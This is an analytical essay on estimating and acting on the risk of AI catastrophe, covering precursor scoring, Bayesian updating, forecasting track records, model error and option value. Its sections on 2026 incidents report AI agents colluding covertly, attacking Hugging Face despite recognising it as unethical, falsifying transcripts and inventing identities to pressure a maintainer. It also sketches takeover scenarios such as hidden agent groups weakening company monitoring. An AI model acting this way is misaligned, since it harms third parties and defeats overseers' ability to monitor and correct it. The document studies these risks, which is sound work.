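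Adding up the scores gives an estimate of total risk. Suppose a group of reactors runs for a combined 1,000 years and has ten near misses that each score 1 in 10,000 and one that scores 1 in 100. The expected number of core-damage accidents from these events is 0.011, or one per 91,000 reactor-years, even though none has occurred. Counting the near misses would be misleading, because the worst one contributes ten times as much as the other ten combined. In the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), two of the 74 precursors listed from 2015 to 2024 similarly account for about 65% of the total risk.

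The method works only for accidents that the model includes. If the model omits basement flooding, for example, a blocked drain will score zero.

### What an AI version would need

Analysts would first have to define the accident. Inspectors can confirm that a reactor core is damaged, but people disagree about what would count as a permanent loss of control. Analysts would then need to list the barriers that had not failed when an incident ended, and estimate the chance that each would have failed if the earlier ones had. Suppose an incident involving AI agents ended with four barriers left before a lasting takeover. If each had a 10% chance of failing, the incident would score 1 in 10,000. At 50% each, it would score 1 in 16. Without failure records like those for pumps and valves, analysts would be guessing the probabilities of much the same steps that Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about.

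Estimating a failure rate for AI agents would require reports of minor failures and a measure of how much the agents are used. US plant operators must report events by law, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes disclosure by AI developers as embryonic and voluntary.

Investigators would need access too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what the evaluator METR thinks they should establish, including which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether training had rewarded the behaviour. METR also wants to know whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Of these questions, the last is the closest to a precursor score, and investigators could partly answer it by rerunning the agent in altered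 conditions.

A warning scale is a simpler alternative. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. It tracks seven indicators, such as deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. The scale runs from level 0, with no sign of any indicator, to level 5, at which control has fundamentally broken down and corrective measures don't work. The levels are easier to assign than probabilities, but nobody can add them up or convert them into a chance of catastrophe.

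### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents contacted one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that lasted several days.

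An early account in Fortune (2026) suggested that the models were only looking for test answers and may not have considered this cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained the answers. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined in anyway.

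OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot", but there were earlier warning signs. An agent left the first unauthorised message on a message board on 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

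Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one case, the model reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, but concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. Six in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but the rate could be much higher among runs with internet access.

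In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests in which it had deliberately allowed agents internet access. The Institute for Security and Technology counts 17 unsanctioned actions in those tests, 15 of them by a Claude Mythos 5 agent. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused, and the UK institute found no evidence of harm.

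According to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, agents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic broke into hundreds of systems belonging to American and Australian companies and public bodies during 2026. This count is a poor measure of independent failures, since one group of agents can breach many systems.

These incidents are strong evidence that AI agents can break into real systems, that they sometimes do so after recognising that they shouldn't, and that developers can take weeks to notice. They are weaker evidence that an AI would try to take lasting power, because the agents seem to have been trying to complete their tasks or to look as if they had. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that in all the cases it studied, some safeguards were switched off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route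 to the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack.

The institute rated the incidents at level 2, which covers isolated incidents outside the laboratory. Its description of level 4 includes three or more indicators in a single case and evidence of strategic concealment. The institute had identified three indicators in the UK case. Three weeks after the rating, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined. But the description of level 4 also includes widespread incidents, so the right rating depends on how many of the conditions have to be met.

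### How far an incident should move an estimate

Suppose AI eventually causes an irreversible catastrophe in 50 of 1,000 equally likely futures, so the prior probability is 5%. Suppose also that a certain kind of incident occurs in 80% of the catastrophic futures and 40% of the others, or 40 catastrophic futures and 380 safe ones. Someone who sees the incident should raise the probability to 40 out of 420, or about 9.5%.

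The same result comes from multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the incident is in a catastrophic future as in a safe one:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1/19) × 2 = 2/21 ÷ 19/21.

Odds of 2 to 19 equal a probability of 9.5%. The next table shows how the answer changes with other priors and ratios. The lowest prior is the sceptics' median at the start of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, and the highest is the concerned group's.

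| Likelihood ratio | Prior of 0.1% | Prior of 5% | Prior of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 2.6% | 14% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.5% | 40% |
| 10 | 1% | 34% | 77% |

As with the questions the institute chose to split the two groups, an incident is informative only if its probability depends on whether a catastrophe is coming. An incident that nearly everyone expected can be alarming, but it shouldn't change anyone's estimate much.

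Several incidents aren't necessarily much stronger evidence than one. Three independent incidents, each twice as likely to occur if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, would raise an estimated probability of catastrophe from 5% to about 30%. But if careless testing explains all three, the second and third add little evidence to the first.

### Rival readings of the Hugging Face attack

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the attack was far worse than earlier failures. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she says that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She expects that within six months AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. Those agents could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more of its work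 to AI, they could gain control of the development of later systems, on which governments and armies might by then depend.

Her "50%" is an impression of how far an incident went, rather than a probability. A precursor analyst would want to know the chance of completing the remaining steps, which could be low even if the incident had gone more than halfway. When a commenter doubted that most routes to a takeover would be open within six months, another commenter replied that her forecast covered only the first step.

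Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists several mitigating factors, including that the safeguards were disabled and that a hacking test encourages hacking. It still considers the attack a clear case of an AI pursuing success at a task in ways its developers did not intend, as many people worried about AI had predicted. It classifies the attack as misbehavior, which it distinguishes from an AI escaping and working to evade human control.

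The opposing view is that the attack mostly revealed bad engineering. Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* calls it a systems problem more than an alignment problem. The Foundation for American Innovation compares it to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that disabled about 6,000 computers in 1988, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm led to a permanent emergency response team, and the foundation argues that institutions learn from such accidents. But building the wider response network took until about 2005, and the foundation doubts there is that much time now.

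The likelihood ratio is close to 1 if the main cause was a badly isolated test, because companies will make such mistakes whether or not AI is ultimately dangerous. It is higher if the main cause was that training makes capable agents pursue success regardless of limits, because that tendency would persist after the company fixed the test. OpenAI found some evidence for both. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. An earlier training run had also rewarded cheating by probing the computer systems around a task, and such cheating became more common during that run.

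An incident can also change the risk it reveals, because people respond to it. OpenAI paused some of its training after the 2026 incidents, and a worse one might lead governments to act, as some members of the expert panel expected. The panel also estimated the timing of a much larger warning, an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both experts and superforecasters see an even chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2035.

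### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that failures by today's systems can't settle whether an AI powerful enough to take over would do so. Engineers can survive and correct an AI's failures while it is too weak to take over, but once it is strong enough, one failure of the wrong kind is irreversible. Methods developed before that point have to work after it, when the AI is more capable and has options it never had before. Because nobody can safely test whether such an AI would take over, the methods must work the first time they are used under those conditions, much as a space probe must work after launch because engineers can no longer repair it by hand.

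A clean test can be weak evidence that an AI is safe while a failure is strong evidence that it is dangerous, as long as failures are rare. Suppose dangerous systems misbehave in 10% of tests and safe ones in 1%. If the prior probability of danger is 5%, one clean test lowers it only to 4.6%, while one failure raises it to 34%. Many clean tests would add up to strong reassurance, unless dangerous systems could recognise the tests. An AI that would seize power if it could and one that never would may behave identically while neither is able to. Good behaviour would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, but so would bad behaviour, and the Hugging Face attack would not help distinguish the two kinds of AI.

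Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), accepts that developers must get the first critical attempt right, but argues that they can learn from earlier failures. If AI improves gradually, each system is only slightly more capable than one that people have already studied. Systems will probably try to deceive or escape before they are good at it, and developers can then look for the cause and test a remedy on the next model. The Hugging Face attack is consistent with this argument, since agents coordinated and tampered with records while people could still stop them and read their reasoning.

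Even if AI improves gradually, lessons from earlier systems may not apply to later ones. A developer might train away the visible behaviour and leave its cause in place, and a small increase in ability can be enough to cross a threshold. The disagreement is largely about whether people will learn to detect and remove dangerous intentions in AI before it becomes able to hide them. Cotra, who takes an intermediate position, regards the attack as a real warning but isn't sure there will be another as clear, because future agents could cover their tracks better and companies could conceal the problem. The agents in July were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people.

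### Statistical signs of a tipping point

Some systems show warning signs before a sudden change, even without a near miss. A healthy lake recovers quickly from a small disturbance, such as a storm that washes in fertiliser. It recovers more slowly as it approaches a tipping point, beyond which algae take over. Successive measurements then become more alike, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation, and the swings grow larger because the effects of disturbances accumulate.

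In a simple model, a fraction a of each disturbance remains at the next measurement. The autocorrelation between successive measurements is a, and the variance is

s² / (1 − a²),

where s² is the variance of the random shocks. The variance is 1.3 times that of the shocks when a is 0.5, about 5 times when a is 0.9, and about 50 times when a is 0.99. An observer might therefore see the danger rising without knowing where the tipping point is.

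Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings tested the reliability of early warning signals of collapse. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), they simulated systems that sometimes collapsed by chance, without getting closer to a tipping point. The systems that collapsed often showed the warning signs anyway, so researchers who study only past collapses will overrate the signals. In *Quantifying limits to detection of early warning for critical transitions* (2012), they showed that common indicators can also miss a real transition, and that making an indicator more sensitive produces more false alarms. For example, if 20 of 1,000 lakes are approaching collapse, a test that detects 80% of them but also flags 10% of the others will raise 114 alarms, of which only 16 are correct.

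Predicting the date is even harder. *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to a major Atlantic ocean current. The predicted date of collapse ranged from 2050 to 8065, depending on the data and assumptions.

AI has no obvious equivalent of the lake, because the method needs a long series of measurements of one system that small shocks disturb while a slow pressure pushes it towards a threshold. Developers replace their models every few months and change the instructions and safeguards in between, so a jump in the variance of misbehaviour might only reflect the switch to a new model. A sudden gain in ability could also carry a system past a threshold too quickly for any slowing in its recovery from shocks to appear.

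### Signs of gradual disempowerment

People might be disempowered without any attack or accident. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human needs. Competition discourages companies and countries from limiting this replacement, and losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to keep it in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence the laws that protect workers.

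"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy, as distinct from human labour and ordinary capital, and how much of the culture people consume comes from AI. In government, it proposes tracking AI's role in making and applying law, and whether legislation is becoming too complex for people to follow. Economists and governments could collect much of this information now, without waiting for an incident.

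However, these indicators mostly measure how much people use AI, while irreversible disempowerment depends on whether they could still overrule or replace it. For example, two tax offices might each use AI to draft 90% of their decisions. In one, trained staff reject some of the drafts and could take over within a week. In the other, staff approve everything and nobody remembers how to do the work. AI's share of the work is the same in both, but only the first office could easily stop relying on it. Regular drills could reveal this difference by measuring how long each office takes to resume work without AI. Drills would be less informative about a whole economy, because an office that can manage without AI for a week while everyone else's systems are running might not manage if all of them stopped.

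## Why the estimates are hard to check

Forecasters can check an election prediction against the result within months. But if one forecaster puts the chance of an irreversible AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.4% and another puts it at 20%, decades may pass without an outcome that contradicts either of them. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect checks, mainly forecasters' records on other questions and how often similar arguments have turned out to be wrong.

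### The case against the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued 2026) that governments should not rely on these forecasts. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory of how the event comes about, or a good forecasting record, and that all three fail for AI.

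They accept that choosing a reference class always takes judgement and is harder for some events than others. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers it counts. A country's exit from the euro is harder to classify, and extinction caused by AI is harder still. They argue that nobody can use animal extinctions or the industrial revolution to work out whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

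Theory can help estimate the risk from asteroids because physics links an asteroid's size to the damage it does. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level systems would need by comparing them with the brain, but those estimates don't address loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor found speculation instead of quantitative models in the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave. One idea was that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone.

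The new introduction to the reissued essay says that numbers are generally good for forecasting, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The essay's objection is to using them in public policy. When a government restricts the release of AI models, the people who lose out can reasonably ask why, and an unexplained estimate of 10% is not a reason. This objection is strong against a bare number but weaker against an argument like Carlsmith's, which gives readers premises to dispute, although the probability of each premise is still a judgement.

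### How many questions a track record needs

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, to show why a forecasting record can't confirm an estimate of AI catastrophe. Both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, while G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the two forecasters answer different questions.

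F and G would each need to answer about 100 million questions for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, they would each need to answer about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates very rare events.

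The number of questions needed is roughly

N = 2.7 × V / d²,

where d is F's average advantage per question and V is the variance of the difference between their scores. With a floor of 1%, d is only 0.000025 under the logarithmic score, because 99% of the questions don't involve the floor at all. V is about 0.5, since F may simply have had luckier questions than G.

Much of this difficulty disappears if F and G answer the same questions. They then get the same score whenever the true probability is above 1%, and V falls to about 0.000025. Only the top row of this table comes from the essay. The other rows are new calculations that apply the formula above to the essay's assumptions.

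| Questions each forecaster answers | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, as the essay estimates | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, calculated more exactly | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

Researchers could write a thousand questions about rare events, such as bank failures, floods and plane crashes, but it would be harder to find a thousand that resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough for skill at forecasting them to apply to it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody would believe an accurate election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. The questions would also have to be independent, and a thousand questions about AI in the same decade might all depend on how fast the technology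 advanced.

Checking smaller probabilities takes more forecasting questions. In 2022, the AI experts' median forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.02%. By the rule of three, it would take about 15,000 comparable events, none of which happened, to show that 0.02% was too high for such events.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who puts 0% on something that then happens, so unsure forecasters have reason to avoid very low numbers. But under these rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average of the probabilities they consider plausible. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should report about 5%, which is also the right figure to use for a bet. The scoring rule can therefore explain why a forecast is above the forecaster's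 median, but that doesn't make the forecast a mistake.

Forecasts are also harder to check because people react to them. If a forecast of 20% leads governments to sign a treaty and no catastrophe follows, the outcome won't show whether 20% was too high for a world without the treaty. Beard and colleagues generally take forecasters to assume that people will keep reducing a risk about as much as they did when the estimate was published, but forecasters often don't state this assumption.

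### How the 2022 forecasts have done

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes.

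| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Rapid progress in the same kind of AI system lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. The average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%, favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1, whereas multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent would favour them by about 65 to 1.

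The experts expected climate technology to change faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which helped the no-change rule. That rule would also score very well on questions about catastrophes until the first catastrophe happened.

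The institute had hoped to learn whose long-range estimates deserve more trust, but the correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, had already doubted that short-range accuracy must go together with long-range accuracy. Skill might still be related to the risk estimates, since 38 questions measure it imprecisely, which tends to hide a correlation. But the results give no reason to favor either the forecasters who think the risk is high or those who think it is low.

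The errors on AI progress weaken the case for low estimates of catastrophe only insofar as those estimates depend on slow progress. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 project, for example, expected AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100 and still thought a catastrophe very unlikely. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

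### When the argument itself is wrong

A safety report calculates the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show what happens when a reader allows for model error, the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

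Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed, this adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about 1,000 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The chance that an argument contains a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They divide possible flaws into errors in the theory, in the model that applies it, and in the calculation. Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. One analysis of a particle collider in the United States took about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of destroying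 Earth was below 2 in a billion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

The analysis neglected survivorship bias, and nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. The corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion a year, which shows that a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean the danger is real.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. If the argument had a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, and the flaw a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to disaster, this would add 10^−18 to the probability of disaster, which is 10^22 times as large as 10^−40. A second, independent argument reduces the risk of error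 more than an extra decimal place does. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

Model error matters most for very low estimates, because almost any alternative is higher. For example, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030 was one in a million. If there were a 1% chance that their whole picture of AI was wrong, and a 1% chance of extinction in that case, the risk would be about 1 in 10,000. Forecasters may already have allowed for this, but readers can't tell from a single number.

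When an estimate is higher, allowing for model error can raise or lower it. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that Carlsmith's argument is seriously flawed, and would put the risk at 1% if it is. Averaging that with Carlsmith's 5% gives 3%. But if they think the flaw is the one Soares sees, that survival needs many things to go right, they might put the risk at 50% instead of 1%, which makes the average 27.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the probability that a model is wrong can't be calculated from the model itself, so anyone who makes this correction has to rely on judgement.

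### Two weapons calculations

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists asked whether the explosion could start a runaway fusion reaction in the atmosphere. They correctly calculated that the heated air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it.

In March 1954, American physicists tested a bomb called Castle Bravo in the Pacific. They had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the theory but left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

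Capable physicists who knew the stakes were high made both calculations, so an outsider could not have used their ability or care to decide which one to trust. The size of the safety margin might have been more useful. The Castle Bravo prediction was too low by a factor of roughly two to four. A tenfold margin could have covered an error of that size, but a 50% margin could not.

The physicists could also compare Castle Bravo's yield with their prediction and correct the model. If a nuclear explosion had ignited the atmosphere, contrary to their calculation, nobody would have survived to correct it, so anyone who reviews that calculation today must live in a world where it was right.

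### Why the estimates differ so much

The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, tries to explain why AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within about five years ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. One reason titotal gives is that common sense doesn't set a lower limit on a small probability. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows it is between ten thousand and a few billion, but a small probability can always be a thousand times smaller.

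Trying to sound modest can also produce a bad estimate. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a huge eruption within 50 years, because 1% would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his is about 700 times too high.

Multiplying steps can produce the opposite error. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages of the Republican nomination race, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate had been far too low. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was treating the stages as independent.

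Having data doesn't necessarily narrow the range of estimates. Researchers have fitted a power law to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, and extending it to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism within 50 years. If the line on the graph curved down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

Some published figures aren't their authors' best guesses. Rowe and Beard report that Martin Hellman deliberately understated the probability of nuclear war because he thought more people would then take it seriously.

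The choice of method adds to the spread. Beard and colleagues rated ten ways of estimating existential risk on rigour, on how they handle uncertainty, on how easily small research groups can use them, and on their usefulness for policy. Here are six of them:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
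| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured expert panels, such as Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

In a 2020 review of methods for estimating such risks, every method scored low or very low on at least one criterion, and none was named best overall. All the estimates of AI risk in the review relied at least partly on subjective opinion. The review recommended wider use of structured panels.

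The ratings are judgements too. In their 2018 paper, two of the three authors had rated extrapolation "high" for rigour and one person's judgement "high" for handling uncertainty. The criteria changed somewhat between the two papers, but the reversals suggest that experts can disagree about the quality of a method as well as its results.

### The case for stating a number anyway

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to rely on rough probabilities based on expert judgement. If they don't write a probability down, they are still relying on a judgement, but it is harder for anyone to challenge.

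Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements themselves when they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which implies a comparison between two probabilities. A reader commenting on the essay objects that someone who considers the forecasts unreliable can't be confident of this either. Narayanan and Kapoor say, in reply to a related point, that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit people's freedom. Whether that answers the objection depends on whether leaving AI unrestricted needs a justification too.

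Giving a number can also reveal a disagreement that words hide. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor give this as an example of how differently people interpret the same number. They add that 15% is about a thousand times higher than they would call techno-optimistic, which implies that their own threshold is around 0.015%.

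How accurate an estimate must be depends on its purpose. Rowe and Beard point out that a cost-benefit analysis of a policy requires a fairly accurate probability, whereas setting priorities may require only a ranking. They cite an estimate of the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact: one in 10 million a year, or less than 1 in 100,000 by 2100. Even if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for AI-caused extinction by 2100 were 100 times too high, AI would still rank above asteroids, but the figure would be far too uncertain for setting an insurance premium.

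Rowe and Beard warn that a wrong or overconfident number can lead to worse decisions than no number, and they ask forecasters to state what each estimate is for. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind each figure as well. They praise the 2022 tournament for providing these explanations, but they don't think policymakers should use its results.

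## Choosing when a step cannot be undone

A company that holds back an AI system this year can still release it next year, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Economists have studied choices with this imbalance since the 1970s, starting with decisions about forests and other land. They found that people who compare only average outcomes take irreversible steps too often.

### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed why averaging the possible outcomes leaves this value out. Henry's example was a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. If planners spare a forest, their successors can still cut it down, but nobody can quickly replace an old forest.

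Suppose a road is worth 10, and the forest will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with equal probability. The forest is worth 9 on average, so a planner who compares averages will build the road. If she waits a year, she will learn what the forest is worth, but the delay lowers the value of the road to 9. She will then build the road if the forest is worth 0 and keep the forest if it is worth 18. Waiting gives her 13.5 on average instead of 10, so she is better off waiting even if she isn't averse to risk.

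*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) applies the same reasoning to business investment. A firm should make an irreversible investment only when waiting would cost more than the information gained is expected to be worth. In the road example, the information is worth 4 on average and the delay costs 0.5, so waiting is better. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this preference for waiting can fail when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

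### A two-period example

Suppose an AI developer can launch a system now or test it for one period first. A launched system yields a benefit B in each period. With probability p the system is unsafe, and launching it also causes a loss L. Waiting forgoes B once, and the test detects an unsafe system with probability d, in which case the developer never launches it. The average results are

launch now: 2B − pL

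wait: B − pL + pd(L − B).

Each detection avoids the loss L but also gives up the benefit B. Waiting is therefore better when

p × d × (L − B) > B.

If B is 1, L is 100 and p is 5%, d must exceed about 20%. This assumes no false alarms. If the test wrongly rejected 10% of safe systems, the threshold would rise only to 22%.

With these numbers, launching now gives an average result of −3, which is worse than the 0 from cancelling the project. If a test detects half of all unsafe systems, a clean result leaves a 2.6% chance of danger, and launching would still do more harm than good on average. The test has to detect at least 81% of unsafe systems before a clean result justifies a launch.

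| Chance that the system is unsafe | Average result of launching now | Detection rate at which waiting beats launching now | Detection rate at which a clean test justifies launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | Impossible | Any |
| 1.5% | 0.5 | 67% | 34% |
| 2% | 0 | 51% | 51% |
| 5% | −3 | 20% | 81% |
| 10% | −8 | 10% | 91% |

When the danger is 1%, even a perfect test isn't worth waiting for, because it prevents an average net loss of 0.99 and waiting for it means losing 1. As the danger grows, a weaker test can make waiting better than launching at once, but the test must be stronger to justify launching at all.

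The case for delay depends on detecting the danger before onset. If an unsafe system recognised every test and behaved well during it, d would be zero. Waiting would then postpone the risk without reducing it, and the benefits during the delay would be lost. This is why evidence from incidents and early warnings matters so much.

### Growth against extinction risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how large a risk might be worth taking from how much people value consumption and life. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by g and carries a probability h of ending humanity. Society should keep using the AI until

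v = g / h,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States v is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them.

If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and the annual risk h is 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. If h is 2%, g/h is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so society shouldn't start. The break-even risk is about 1.7% a year. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% for illustration.

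How long v takes to reach 10 depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, however rich they are. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling that even infinite consumption can't exceed. The results for a yearly risk of 1% are:

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
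|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones's second model puts all the risk at the moment of adoption. The highest acceptable probability of extinction is

1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI, if people survive),

where U is the total well-being of present and future people, with later years counting for less. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest acceptable risk when AI raises growth to 10% or makes consumption infinite at once, with and without a halving of the death rate.

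| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much because extra years, unlike extra consumption, don't lose value as people get richer. Someone who counted every year equally would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death to double their lifespan.

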